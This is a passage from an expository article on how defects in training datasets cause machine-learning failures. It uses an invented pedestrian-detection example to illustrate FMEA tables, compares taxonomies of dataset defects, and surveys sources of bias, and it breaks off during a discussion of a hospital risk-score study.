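# Training data defects as causes of machine-learning failure

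## Datasets, defects and failure mode analysis

A machine-learning model is a computer program that gets its behaviour from examples rather than from rules written by an engineer. The engineer chooses a collection of examples, called the dataset, and a training algorithm adjusts the program until its answers fit them. If the examples are incomplete or wrong, the program's behaviour can be wrong in the same way. Engineers who build cars, aircraft and medical devices already have methods for tracing a failure back to its cause. One of the most widely used, failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), takes the form of a table and can also be applied to data.

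### Learning from labelled records

In supervised learning, each example consists of a record and a label. The record might be a photograph, and the label is the answer the model should give for it, such as the position of every pedestrian in the picture. During training, the algorithm passes through the data many times, comparing the model's output with the label and changing the model's numerical parameters to reduce the difference. Developers usually divide the examples into three sets. The algorithm fits the parameters to the training set. Developers use the validation set to compare versions of the model and to choose settings, such as the confidence score required to report a pedestrian. They keep the test set out of training and these choices so that they can use it to estimate how often the finished model will be wrong on new records. The estimate becomes less reliable the more the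 test records differ from those the model processes in real use.

In an invented example, a manufacturer fits a car with a camera and a model that finds pedestrians in the camera's images. When the car is about to hit a pedestrian, it brakes by itself, a function known as automatic emergency braking. The manufacturer states an operational design domain (ODD), the conditions in which the system has to work: paved roads in town and country, speeds up to 60 km/h, dry weather or rain, and day or night, with or without street lighting. The ODD excludes snow and fog. Pedestrians may be any age and may stand, walk or run.

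In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) published a complete safety case (a documented argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe) for the machine-learning component of SMIRK, a pedestrian emergency-braking system that runs in a driving simulator. In their hazard analysis, they found two ways the system could cause harm. It can miss a pedestrian, with a high risk of death, although the driver may still brake. It can also brake for something that is not a pedestrian, which they call ghost braking and which the driver cannot counteract.

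### The steps of a dataset

The work on a dataset runs through six steps: specify, collect, annotate, process, split and maintain. SMIRK's documentation shows what most of them involve.

A dataset specification states what the data must contain. The SMIRK team required, among other things, pedestrians at every distance from 10 to 100 m and at every pace from standing still to running at 15 km/h. They collected the data with a script that ran 616 scenarios in the simulator for each of eight human figures, 4,928 in all, and captured ten images a second. The maker of a real car would send out vehicles with cameras, and the contents of the dataset would depend on the hours, routes and weather of those drives.

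Annotation attaches the labels. A simulator can output the exact outline of each figure it draws, but for real photographs people commonly draw a box around each pedestrian by hand. SMIRK's rules require each box to enclose the whole person and to be at most 10% larger, in any dimension, than the smallest box that would do so. Processing converts the collected files into the form the training program accepts. For SMIRK this meant little more than converting outlines into boxes, but a team with real footage may also have to resize images and discard unusable ones.

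Borg and colleagues used about 80% of their development data for training and the rest for validation. They kept one further set for the developers' own tests and another for independent testing by engineers who had no part in building the model. They also kept each human figure within a single set, because images from such a narrow operational design domain (ODD) vary little. As a result, the training set contained three figures, all adults, and the only child appeared in the independent test set. An analyst who checked only the collection as a whole would find a child and could miss that the training set had none.

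Maintenance begins once the system is in use. The inputs it meets in operation may drift away from those in its training set, a problem that Salay and Czarnecki (2018), in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, list among those still unsolved in general. A dataset that is adequate at release can therefore become inadequate some years later, even if no one changes it.

### Faults, errors and failures

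Safety engineers distinguish the cause of a malfunction, called a fault, from its consequences. A fault, such as a cracked pipe or a wrong line of code, produces an incorrect state inside the system, called an error. A failure occurs when the system no longer performs its function. In *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, Burton (2022) adapts this scheme from the dependability model of Avizienis and colleagues to learned models. In his version, a limitation in the training data or the model's architecture causes an insufficiency in the trained model. The insufficiency has no visible effect until a particular kind of input, which he calls a triggering condition, causes the model to produce a wrong output. Other software may still catch the wrong output, for instance with a plausibility check or a redundant calculation. If nothing compensates and the system takes an unsafe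 action, the result is a safety-related failure.

Suppose the recording crews for the hypothetical detector work office hours in summer. The dataset then has almost no images from after dark, and the model learns what pedestrians look like in daylight. Two years later, someone in a dark coat steps onto an unlit road. Neither the model nor any other component detects the person, and the car does not brake. The fault came from the recording schedule, which was set long before there was a model to test.

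A dataset defect is a property of a dataset that makes it unfit for a stated use, so the same data can be defective for one use and not for another. (ISO/PAS 8800, an automotive specification for AI safety, uses the term "dataset insufficiency".) SMIRK's data include no night scenes, which is not a defect because its ODD is clear daytime weather with the sun overhead and the headlights off. If the manufacturer of the invented car trained its detector on the same images, the lack of night scenes would be a serious defect. Neither use requires images of snow, so leaving them out would not be a defect in either case.

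Burton gives a formal condition for safety that makes the same dependence explicit:

for every input *i*: *A*(*i*) ⇒ *G*(*i*, *M*(*i*))

*A* stands for the assumptions about the operating conditions, *M*(*i*) for the output of the machine-learning system, and *G* for the guarantee that the output must satisfy. A night image does not satisfy *A* for SMIRK, so no output SMIRK gives for it can violate the condition. The invented detector's assumptions do cover night images, so its output for the same image must satisfy *G*.

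Since nobody can check every input, Burton replaces the condition with a probability. *G* must hold for at least a set share of the inputs that satisfy *A*, weighted by how often each occurs in the ODD. In an invented example, the detector misses 1% of pedestrians by day and 10% by night, and a fifth of all encounters happen at night. Its overall miss rate is 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 10% = 2.8%. If the manufacturer tolerates 2%, the detector passes for an ODD limited to daytime but fails for its actual ODD. Burton cautions that any such rate is an approximation, because the true distribution of inputs is never fully known for something as complex as automated driving.

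### What is peculiar to learned software

ISO 26262, the international standard for the functional safety of road vehicles, covers harm from malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems. It requires manufacturers to use analyses such as FMEA to find out how faults lead to dangerous failures. In *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017) examined the standard's first edition (2011) and asked whether machine learning introduces faults and failures that programmed software does not have.

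In their view, machine learning introduces some new kinds of fault but no new kinds of failure. Faults in the network's topology, the learning algorithm or the training set are specific to machine learning. Other faults only look new. If a neuron in a running network changes its connections at random, for example, the fault is a conventional one in the software that executes the network. They argued that the faults specific to machine learning can only raise the model's error rate, which results in an incorrect output for some input, and most software already fails this way. They concluded that the standard's existing rules for failure analysis still apply, and recommended that it also require fault-finding tools made for machine learning.

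The output alone therefore does not identify the cause. A missed pedestrian looks the same whether the dataset lacked night images, the annotators overlooked people in dark clothes, or a processing script attached labels to the wrong files. Each cause calls for a different repair. An analyst could look for the cause in a programmed component by reading its code, but a learned model is harder to inspect. Salay and Czarnecki calculated what share of the verification and testing methods in ISO 26262 would remain applicable, giving more weight to the methods that the standard recommends more strongly. When people cannot interpret the implementation, as with a neural network, 97% of the testing methods remain applicable but only 26% of the verification methods do, even if a full specification exists. Engineers can thus show that a detector misses pedestrians and still be unable to find the reason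 by inspecting the network, so they have to look for it in the data and in how the data was produced.

The training set also cannot serve as the standard of correctness. A specification covers a potentially infinite number of cases, as Salay and Czarnecki point out, while a training set contains only the cases somebody collected, and dangerous situations are often rare. According to the 2017 paper, training is not verification, because the trained model is "correct by construction" with respect to its training set, up to the limits of the model and the algorithm. A model trained without night images will agree well with its training data, but that agreement does not show how well it works at night.

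The argument about failures leaves out their pattern, which can point to a data fault even when the type of failure is ordinary. A single error rate hides this pattern because it treats all errors alike, so test results need to be broken down by condition. Burton's possible safety requirements include a limit on successive errors and an even distribution of errors across classes of input. Suppose two detectors each miss one pedestrian in fifty. Misses scattered over all conditions give little evidence of their cause, but if nearly all of one detector's misses happen after dark, the recording schedule is an obvious place to look.

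Salay and colleagues thought that improving the training set alone was unlikely to bring the error rate low enough for functions in the higher risk classes. They wanted those functions to have fault tolerance as well. For example, a system could run two pedestrian recognisers with different models and training sets, and treat a disagreement between them as a sign of a possible error.

### The FMEA table

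An FMEA records possible failures before they happen. Shefa and Topcu (2025), in *An Analysis of Early-Stage Functional Safety Analysis Methods*, describe a generic procedure. Analysts list the system's functions and establish how each could fail. They then look for the causes and work out the effects, both locally and at higher levels of the system. Finally, they rate each failure mode and propose actions. The team should come from several disciplines, according to *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, a paper on the method's validity in health care. Each failure mode gets a row, and a row for the invented detector might read as follows, with its columns listed vertically for legibility.

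| Column | What the analysts enter | Entry for the pedestrian detector |
|---|---|---|
| Item | The part or function under analysis | Find every pedestrian in the car's path |
| Failure mode | The manner in which it could fail | Misses a pedestrian at night |
| Effect | What follows for the system and for people | The car does not brake and hits the pedestrian |
| Severity (S) | How serious the effect is | 9 |
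| Cause | Why the failure mode could arise | Too few night images in the training set |
| Occurrence (O) | How likely the cause is | 4 |
| Control | The measure that prevents the defect, or detects it before release | Test on held-out images, few of them from night drives |
| Detection (D) | How likely the control is to miss the problem | 6 |
| Risk priority number (RPN) | S × O × D | 9 × 4 × 6 = 216 |
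| Action | What the team will change | Schedule night drives; report night results separately |

Each rating refers to a different entry in the row. *Knowledge graph enhanced retrieval-augmented generation for failure mode and effects analysis* (Bahr, Wehner and colleagues, 2024) formally defines severity as a property of the effect, occurrence as a property of the cause, and detection as a property of the measure. Analysts commonly rate all three from 1 to 10 using a verbal scale. *Online exams and the COVID-19 pandemic* applies FMEA to university examinations, and on its scale a severity of 9 means "serious", an occurrence of 4 means "slight", and a detection rating of 6 means a "low" chance of detection. The detection scale is counterintuitive because a high number means that the control will probably not catch the problem.

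The detection rating can greatly change the RPN. *Evaluation of failure modes and effect analysis for routine risk assessment*, a study of lung radiotherapy at a UK centre, includes a failure mode in which a member of staff overrides a failed dose check. The team rated its severity 9 and its occurrence 4, the same as in the detector's row, but had no means of detecting it, so they rated detection 10, for an RPN of 360. If the car maker built a test set with plenty of night images and the detection rating fell to 2, the detector's RPN would drop from 216 to 72. The maker would then be likely to find out in time, but the training set would be as poor as before. To lower the occurrence rating, the maker would still have to collect the missing images.

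The RPN runs from 1 to 1,000 when ratings use ten-point scales. *A technology-specific risk analysis of surface guided radiation therapy* set 100 as the threshold for closer examination, partly to keep the number of cases manageable, and the detector's 216 would qualify under that rule. An RPN has to be read against its scale, though, because Bahr and colleagues rate from 1 to 5, which makes their highest possible RPN 125. Critics also object to multiplying ratings that are only ranks, and the ratings depend on judgement. In the lung study, individual scores for 17 of the 34 original failure modes differed by more than five points on at least one rating before the team met to agree on them.

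Shefa and Topcu add that FMEA concentrates on individual failures and is poorly suited to those that arise from interactions. A team that lists scarce night images in one row and careless labelling of dark figures in another may not notice that together they leave the model with hardly any usable examples of pedestrians at night. In both rows the dataset defect appears in the cause column, because the team is analysing the detector. In a process FMEA, whose rows follow the steps of the work rather than the parts of the product, the defect moves to the failure mode column, and the analysts then ask what in the collection or annotation caused it.

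## Ways of classifying dataset defects

Researchers and standards bodies have published many lists of dataset defects, but their categories rarely match, mainly because the lists classify defects by different criteria. Some use the property the dataset lacks, some the fault a developer would notice, some the step at which the defect arose, and some the uncertainty it leaves in the finished system.

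A defect in the invented pedestrian detector's training set illustrates the difference. Suppose the night images contain 10,000 pedestrians and the annotators drew boxes around 8,000 of them. Most of the other 2,000 wear dark clothes and stand away from street lamps. Training algorithms for detectors normally treat everything outside the boxes as background, so each missing box removes a useful example of a pedestrian and adds a misleading example of background.

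### By the property the dataset lacks

Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson (2019), in *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle*, surveyed two decades of research on how to show that a learned component is safe enough for its use. They set out four properties that a dataset should have:

- **Relevant:** the data match the intended use. A set of German road signs is not relevant to a car for British roads.
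- **Complete:** the examples are suitably spread over the conditions of use, including combinations of features. A set of animal photographs is incomplete if the type of animal goes together with the background in a way that does not hold in use.
- **Balanced:** the classes and other features occur in suitable proportions within the dataset.
- **Accurate:** the measurements and labels reflect the world correctly.

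Completeness and balance are easy to confuse. An analyst can check balance by counting records, but has to compare the dataset with the ODD to judge completeness. If half the detector's images were taken by day and half at night, the dataset is balanced for light. It is still incomplete if every night image shows a lit street, because the ODD includes unlit roads.

Ashmore and colleagues also consider which inputs a complete dataset should cover. They call the set of all inputs the software can accept *I*. For an image model, this might be every greyscale image of 256 by 256 pixels. Three subsets of *I* matter for safety. The operational domain *O* contains inputs expected in normal use, such as an image taken with a fly on the lens. The failure domain *F* contains inputs that may arrive when another part of the system has failed, such as an image taken through a cracked lens. The adversarial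 domain *A* contains inputs an attacker might supply. A dataset may cover *O* well but contain nothing from *F*.

Under this scheme, the unlabelled pedestrians make the dataset inaccurate, since labelling errors come under accuracy. Someone writing a specification can use that classification to set a limit on the share of night pedestrians without a box, but it doesn't explain how the boxes came to be missing. Ashmore and colleagues found few methods for ensuring accuracy, possibly because researchers often work with ready-made datasets such as ImageNet and rarely have to collect and label their own.

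ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), has a longer list, with nine properties. Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving*, give these as accuracy, completeness, correctness, independence, integrity, representativeness, temporality, traceability and verifiability. They call a dataset complete if all the required data elements, including metadata (information about each record, such as the weather), are filled in and the data cover the input space, safety-critical scenarios and plausible disturbances. They call it independent if no information leaks between its subsets, such as the training and test sets. Putting neighbouring frames of one video into both sets would violate independence.

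The two lists therefore define completeness differently, so two teams can agree on every fact about a dataset and still disagree about whether it is complete. A missing box is a missing data element, so it can count as incompleteness under ISO/PAS 8800, while Ashmore and colleagues would call it inaccuracy. They also treat leakage as a lack of relevance, whereas ISO/PAS 8800 has a separate property for it.

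A team can check a dataset's properties once it attaches numbers to them. Abbaspour and colleagues give the example of requiring at least 10,000 images, all fully annotated. A delivery of 11,000 images with only 9,500 annotated fails, and the team can trace the failure to the 1,500 images that were never annotated. A count like this would probably not reveal the detector's 2,000 missing boxes, because every image in that dataset went through annotation, but the annotators overlooked some of the people.

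ISO/PAS 8800 is recent, and ISO has listed it as due for revision since February 2026, so its nine properties may change. ISO/IEC 5259-2, a data quality standard for machine learning that is not specific to cars, also organises its measures by quality characteristic.

### By the fault observed

Humbatova, Jahangirova and colleagues (2019) based their *Taxonomy of Real Faults in Deep Learning Systems* on things that had gone wrong, rather than on the properties a good dataset would have. They read 1,059 items from GitHub, a site for storing and discussing code, and Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. Only 149 of these concerned faults specific to deep learning. Interviews with 20 researchers and practitioners yielded another 226 instances, for a total of 375 faults of 92 types. The team grouped these from the bottom up.

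One branch of the resulting tree covers the quality of training data. Its main types are too little data, unbalanced data and wrong labels. A general type called "low quality of training data" includes the rest, such as missing pieces of data or images from an unrelated domain. Nearly all the evidence for this branch came from the interviews. Interviewees mentioned a shortage of training data 14 times and wrong labels 12 times, while the online material contained no cases of a shortage and one of wrong labels. Humbatova and colleagues explain this difference by saying that people cannot usually solve such problems by posting a question. Estimates based on bug reports alone would therefore make data defects seem very rare.

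The team surveyed 21 other developers to check the taxonomy. Of these, 95% had encountered problems with training data, the highest figure for any of the 15 categories. Among those who rated such problems, 61% called them critical and 78% said they took a lot of effort to find and fix. The sample is small, and 13 of the 21 respondents came from the researchers' own contacts, so the ranking is more informative than the exact percentages.

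In this taxonomy, the unlabelled pedestrians count as "wrong labels for training data". From this, a developer knows to check the labels rather than the network. But the same heading would also cover badly placed boxes, or annotators missing one person in five at random, by day as well as by night. Other dataset defects fall under different branches. A faulty division into training and test sets belongs to "validation/testing", and errors in preparing the data have their own branch.

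The taxonomy's headings are broader at higher levels of the tree. *An Empirical Study of the Realism of Mutants in Deep Learning* (2025) uses the taxonomy to sort faults from existing collections and places 19 faults from one of them, CleanML, under "training data quality". At that level, a shortage of images and a set of wrong labels fall under the same heading.

Some defects are only suspected at first. *Data Smells* (Foidl, Felderer and Ramler, 2022) borrows a term from software engineering, where a "code smell" is a sign of poor design that is not itself a bug. A data smell is a value or pattern that looks moderately suspicious whatever the data are used for. It becomes a data error only once the context shows that the value is wrong. For example, 999 may be an emergency number in a telephone directory, but in a column of ages it probably stands for a missing entry.

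Foidl and colleagues checked more than 400 search results from academic and practitioners' sources and derived 36 data smells in three categories. Believability smells are implausible values, such as 999. Understandability smells are unusual or ambiguous formats, such as a whole number stored as text. The third category covers inconsistency. The catalogue applies only to single columns of tables, so it doesn't cover a person without a box in a photograph. It could still help with the table that describes the photographs. For example, if the camera software writes 0 in the "hour" column whenever its clock fails, anyone who reads those zeros as midnight will count daytime images as night images and overestimate the amount of night data.

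Hagn, Heinrich and colleagues (2025), in *Handling imperfection*, classify research papers on machine learning with defective data, and the methods in those papers. They identified 150 papers, developed a taxonomy from 134 of them in four rounds and kept the other 16 to test it. The taxonomy has seven dimensions, several with subdivisions, and a paper can have more than one entry under most of them. Some entries record which quality dimension the defect concerns (accuracy, completeness, consistency, currency or another), whether it affects feature values, labels or whole records, and whether it occurs in the training, validation or test data.

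A further entry, the bias type, extends an idea that statisticians use for missing data. The unlabelled pedestrians could be any of its three kinds:

- **Defect completely at random:** annotators overlook one person in five, whatever the scene.
- **Defect at random:** the chance of being overlooked depends only on something the dataset records, such as the hour.
- **Defect not at random:** the chance depends on something the dataset does not record, such as how dark the person looks.

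The last description fits best here, and it affects the repair. A team that knew only the hour of each image could send all the night images back to the annotators, but could not estimate from the existing boxes how many dark figures were missing. Only 36 of the 150 papers state the bias type.

Hagn and colleagues tested whether other people could apply the taxonomy consistently. Eight outside experts agreed with the team's reference classification on 82% of judgements on average. Agreement was 92% on the quality dimension, but only 65% on how the defects had been identified, for instance whether they were naturally present or deliberately introduced. The experts worked from two-page summaries produced by a language model, so these figures may not hold for full papers, let alone raw datasets. One practitioner on the panel wanted the taxonomy to include the reason behind a defect. The team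 declined because the taxonomy doesn't cover events before the data reach the analyst, so a safety analyst who needs the cause has to find it by other means.

### By the step at which the defect arises

Classification by step assigns each defect to the step in making or maintaining the dataset that introduced it. The steps vary by source. ISO's dataset life cycle consists of requirements, design, implementation, verification, validation and maintenance. Ashmore and colleagues distinguish collection, preprocessing, augmentation (deriving new records from existing ones) and analysis. Labelling is part of implementation in the ISO scheme and part of preprocessing in Ashmore's. The six-step division into specifying, collecting, annotating, processing, splitting and maintaining makes labelling a separate step (annotating), which is convenient because a separate group of people often does it.

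At first sight the missing boxes are an annotation defect. They could have arisen at other steps, though:

- **Specify:** the instructions told annotators to mark only people who are "clearly visible".
- **Collect:** the camera's exposure was too short, so the figures barely show in the image.
- **Annotate:** the annotators were working too fast and overlooked them.
- **Process:** the annotators did draw the boxes, but a conversion script later discarded those with low contrast.

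The training set looks the same in the first, third and fourth cases, and nearly the same in the second. To tell them apart, someone has to read the instructions, compare the annotators' original files with the converted ones and have a second person label a sample of brightened images. Classification by step therefore takes more work than the other methods, which need only the finished dataset, but the team learns who has to change what. If the instructions caused the defect, annotating the data again under the same instructions will produce the same gaps.

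Dataset defects can be classified by the step that introduced them. A process failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) follows the order of the work, as do an eleven-step FMEA for machine learning and several frameworks for sources of bias. The step alone is a poor guide to severity. Annotation errors can include both boxes that are slightly too large and pedestrians with no box, but only the missing boxes train the detector to ignore people.

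### By the uncertainty it creates

The remaining principle starts from the car on the road. Czarnecki and Salay (2019), in *Towards a Framework to Manage Perceptual Uncertainty for Safe Automated Driving*, treat perception as a kind of measurement. Engineers who measure a length never know the true value, so they estimate how far off the result could reasonably be and look for everything that contributes to the doubt. Czarnecki and Salay propose doing the same for a system that perceives pedestrians, and name seven contributing factors:

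| Factor | Source of the uncertainty |
|---|---|
| F1, conceptual | People interpret the concept "pedestrian" differently |
| F2, development coverage | The training and test situations do not cover the concept and the ODD |
| F3, situation | Distance, darkness, clutter or an obstacle makes the person hard to see |
| F4, sensor | The camera's range, resolution, noise or position limits what it records |
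| F5, labelling | Annotators disagree or make mistakes |
| F6, model | Nobody knows exactly what the model has learned |
| F7, operational domain | Situations or sensors in use differ from those in training |

The factors influence one another. A vague concept (F1) makes it harder to choose suitable scenes (F2) and leads annotators to label the same scene differently (F5). Poor visibility (F3) and a weak sensor (F4) also increase labelling uncertainty. Gaps in the training situations increase uncertainty about the model (F6).

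The missing boxes come under F5, and the links suggest where to look for causes. Czarnecki and Salay define a pedestrian as a person within a road who is neither a rider nor in a vehicle. Annotators might disagree about whether this includes someone standing on the kerb, which would be a problem of concept. The dark clothes suggest that the situation was also a cause, and a noisy camera would make the people harder to see. The missing boxes in turn affect what the model learns. They may even make it confident in the wrong answer, since training has rewarded it for finding nothing where these people stand. A warning based on low confidence might then not appear.

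Of the four principles, this one comes closest to the question a safety engineer has to answer, which is how wrong the car's perception of the road could be. It is also the least tested. In their position paper, Czarnecki and Salay derive the factors by argument without measuring how much each contributes, and they leave the systematic analysis of measurement for later work.

### How the defect classes map onto the schemes

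Seven classes of defect cover most of the cases above. A coverage gap is a condition inside the ODD for which the dataset has too few examples or none. Selection bias is a difference between the dataset and the population of use caused by how records entered the dataset. Systematic label errors are wrong or missing labels that follow a pattern. Duplicates are identical or nearly identical records. Leakage occurs when training uses information that will not be available in operation, or when the test data depend on the training data. A corrupted record has damaged contents, and a stale record was correct when captured but is wrong by the time of training.

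| Defect class | Ashmore and colleagues | ISO/PAS 8800 | Humbatova and colleagues | Hagn and colleagues | Usual step | Czarnecki and Salay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage gap | Complete | Completeness | Not enough or unbalanced training data | Completeness | Specify, collect | F2 |
| Selection bias | Complete, balanced | Representativeness | Unbalanced training data | Completeness, with a bias type | Collect | F2, F7 |
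| Systematic label error | Accurate | Accuracy, correctness; completeness if labels are missing | Wrong labels for training data | Accuracy or completeness, in labels | Annotate | F5, sometimes F1 |
| Duplicate records | Balanced | Independence, if copies span two sets | Unbalanced training data | Other (uniqueness) | Collect, process | F2 |
| Leakage | Relevant | Independence | Faulty split, under validation/testing | No clear place | Split, process | F7, in part |
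| Corrupted record | Accurate | Integrity | Low quality of training data; wrong preprocessing | Accuracy, consistency | Collect, process | F4, if the sensor is the cause |
| Stale record | Relevant, accurate | Temporality | Low quality of training data | Currency | Maintain | F7 |

Some of these placements come from the sources. Ashmore and colleagues explicitly classify leakage and label errors, and Abbaspour and colleagues explicitly classify leakage and missing night scenes. Humbatova and colleagues match repeated data to "unbalanced training data" when they compare their taxonomy with a set of artificial faults. Most of the other placements are interpretations, and an analyst with a particular dataset might reasonably choose differently.

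The table has no column for data smells because they are signs of possible defects, not a class of defect. A zero in the "hour" column may come from a corrupted record, and an ambiguous date may hide the fact that a record is out of date. Leakage has the weakest matches in the table. Copies of training images in the test set make the test result less reliable, but they don't worsen the detector's perception. Engineers would estimate the uncertainty from that test result, and none of the seven factors clearly covers a flaw in it.

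### Overlaps between the classes

The classes can overlap. If crews record only in office hours, the dataset has a coverage gap at night and also selection bias, because working hours determined which scenes it contains. Either defect can also occur alone. An unbiased sample of real traffic might include only three wheelchair users, which is too few to learn from. Another dataset of a million images might be biased because night scenes make up 10% of its images but 20% of the scenes the system encounters in use, yet its 100,000 night images may be enough to learn from.

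Duplicates and leakage also overlap only partly. Two copies of an image in the training set give that scene extra weight, but duplication causes leakage only when the copies are split between the training and test sets. Leakage can also happen without duplicates. In an example from Ashmore and colleagues, patients already diagnosed with a disease have distinctive identification numbers, which a diagnostic model can learn to recognise.

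The missing labels on the 2,000 pedestrians can fall into two classes of defect, depending on what the analyst counts. The dataset has no gap if the analyst counts night images, but it may have a serious one if the analyst counts boxed pedestrians in dark clothes at night. If a faulty script removed the boxes, the analyst could arguably call the records corrupted as well.

These overlaps would remain even with sharper definitions, because the class names follow different principles. "Coverage gap" describes the state of a dataset, "selection bias" includes a cause, and "stale record" implies a history. An analyst can assign a defect to every class that fits, much as Hagn and colleagues allow several entries for one paper. For a tally or a risk rating, however, it makes sense to enter the defect once, under the earliest correctable cause. Otherwise the office-hours schedule would appear as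 two problems, and a team that fixed it might believe one remained.

### Choosing a scheme

The property schemes work best for writing and checking data requirements, because a team can set a threshold for each property and test a delivery against it. A road vehicle manufacturer would naturally choose the properties in ISO/PAS 8800, with their definitions written out beside them. Someone who has just received an unfamiliar table can start with the data smells, which can be checked without knowing what the table is for.

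The taxonomy of Humbatova and colleagues suits debugging, and they also propose it as a source of faults to introduce on purpose. A tester could delete a fifth of the bounding boxes in night images from a defect-free dataset, retrain the detector and check whether the existing tests detect the fault. Humbatova and colleagues compared their 92 fault types with the artificial faults then in use and found counterparts for only six. The taxonomy of Hagn and colleagues is more helpful once the defect is known and a team wants a published method for dealing with it.

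Classification by step suits a process FMEA and helps determine who has to act. Classification by uncertainty factor suits the safety argument for the whole vehicle, where engineers must also account for weak sensors and unfamiliar situations, which better labels cannot fix. A team with 2,000 missing boxes would probably need at least two of these schemes. Classifying by step would help it prevent the same fault in the next batch, and classifying by property would let it state how many missing boxes it can accept.

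## Where bias enters a dataset, stage by stage

Suresh and Guttag (2021), in *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm*, follow a machine-learning system from the world it draws on to the decisions people make with it, and identify seven sources of harm. Developers often blame biased data when a model works worse for some people or conditions than for others, but Suresh and Guttag object that this treats a dataset as a fixed object and hides the process that produced it. They call all seven sources "bias" because the word is established, although it means different things in different fields. Three of the sources lie in the data, and the other four in modelling, evaluation and use.

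### Historical, representation and measurement bias

Historical bias exists before anyone collects data. A dataset can sample and measure the world perfectly and still lead to a harmful model, because the world is or was unjust. Suresh and Guttag give the example of word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a program learns from large collections of text to represent the meanings of words. The embeddings associate "nurse" with words for women and "engineer" with words for men. Embeddings trained on one decade's text reflect that decade's prejudices. Checking the texts for accuracy would not reveal the bias, since the texts are genuine.

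Representation bias arises when developers define a population and sample from it. The sample underrepresents part of the population, and the model then works poorly for that part. In ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million labelled images, about 45% of the photographs came from the United States, 1% from China and 2.1% from India. A classifier trained on it was significantly worse at recognising some subjects, such as bridegrooms, in pictures from countries like India and Pakistan. The term covers both selection bias and the coverage gaps that remain in an unbiased sample when a group is small, such as pregnant people in a medical dataset of adults aged 18 to 40. The pedestrian detector's office-hours recordings are another example of representation bias.

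Measurement bias arises when developers choose, collect or compute the features (the model's inputs) and the labels. They often cannot measure what they want to know directly, so they use a proxy, such as a credit score for creditworthiness. The proxy may be too simple, or people may measure it differently or less accurately in some groups than in others. If a company monitors one factory more closely than the others, it will record more mistakes there even if all its workers are equally careful.

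The paper's main example is COMPAS, a program that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend. Models of this kind use arrests as a proxy for crime, but police patrol minority communities more heavily, so the link between crime and arrest differs between groups. The resulting model wrongly rated Black defendants as high-risk more often than white defendants. The detector's 2,000 missing boxes are another example, because the labels are less accurate for people in dark clothes.

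### Aggregation, learning, evaluation and deployment bias

Aggregation bias comes from using one model for several groups when the meaning of an input differs between them. In a study of Twitter posts by gang-involved young people in Chicago, researchers hired people from the community to interpret the posts. Some phrases that might sound aggressive elsewhere were lyrics by a local rapper. A general language tool would probably misclassify them, even if every record in its training data were correct. The pedestrian detector is less prone to this problem, because a car should brake for a person in the road in any town.

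Learning bias arises when choices in training widen the differences in performance. For instance, developers may shrink a model so that it runs on a small computer. The smaller model has limited capacity and retains information about frequent features at the expense of rare ones. If a car maker compressed its detector, the detector could become less accurate on wheelchair users even though no images had changed. Suresh and Guttag added learning bias later. The earlier version of their paper, *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning* (2019), lists only six sources of bias.

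Evaluation bias occurs when a benchmark, a dataset that developers use to compare models, does not represent the people or conditions on which the model will be used. Dark-skinned women made up 7.4% of the images in Adience and 4.4% in IJB-A, two common face benchmarks. A system that failed on every image of a dark-skinned woman in IJB-A could still score 95.6%. Because this bias is in the test data, repairing the training set would not remove it.

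Deployment bias is a mismatch between the problem a model was built to solve and the way people use the model. Developers built risk assessment tools to predict future crime, but courts have also used them to help set the length of sentences. A similar mismatch would arise in the car if drivers trusted the automatic braking so much that they stopped watching the road.

### Why the remedy depends on the source

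Suresh and Guttag show why this matters in practice with a hypothetical example of two colleagues. A medical researcher finds that her model misses more heart attacks in women than in men. After she adds records of women who had heart attacks and retrains the model, it performs better for women. Her co-worker's model rates job applicants and seldom recommends women. He also adds many more records of women, but the model still seldom recommends them. Its labels are people's ratings of earlier candidates, and the ratings in the new records reflect the same prejudice as those in the old ones.

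Their notation shows why. *X* and *Y* stand for the features and outcomes the developers care about, and *X*′ and *Y*′ for what they actually measure. A function *s* draws the sample from the population, *r* turns *X* into *X*′, and *t* turns *Y* into *Y*′. Training produces a model *f* that predicts *Y*′ from *X*′. The function *k* computes the test results, and *h* turns the model's output into a decision. Collecting more records changes only *s*, because every new record still passes through the same *r* and *t*.

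| Source | Where it lies | What developers could change |
|---|---|---|
| Historical | *X* or *Y* across the whole population | Over-sample or under-sample on purpose |
| Representation | The choice of population, or *s* | Redefine the population; sample the missing groups |
| Measurement | *r* or *t* | Choose other features or labels; annotate with more knowledge of the context |
| Aggregation | The assumption that one *f* suits every group | Use a model that allows for group differences; transform the data |
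| Learning | The way training optimises *f* | Change the training objective; a more even sample may also help |
| Evaluation | *k*, or the test data | Report results by subgroup; build better test data |
| Deployment | *h* | Help users weigh the output against other information |

Suresh and Guttag discuss these options in prose rather than in a checklist because they don't want to suggest that any set of remedies works everywhere.

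The detector could need two of the remedies at once. Extra night drives would address the shortage of night images. But if the maker doubled the night recordings and sent them to the same annotators with the same instructions, the dataset would show 20,000 pedestrians at night, with boxes around 16,000. It would have more good examples, but the number of people marked as background would also rise from 2,000 to 4,000. The share of missing boxes would stay at 20% unless the labelling changed.

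A larger faithful sample still reproduces historical bias. Developers can deliberately depart from the true proportions, but then they have to decide which proportions they want, and they cannot get that answer from the data. In 2018, women headed 5% of Fortune 500 companies. The 2019 version of the framework leaves it to the people affected, among others, to decide whether an image search for "CEO" should return the same share of women. Developers who change the proportions would also need to record why, or a later analyst might "correct" the dataset to match the population.

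### Health cost as a proxy for health need

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), by Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, examined a commercial program that American hospitals use to choose patients for extra care, and directly tested a change of label. The program gives each patient a risk score. Patients at or above the 97th percentile are automatically listed for enrolment in the extra care, and those above the 55th are referred to their doctor for consideration. The study used the scores and health records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at one large academic hospital.

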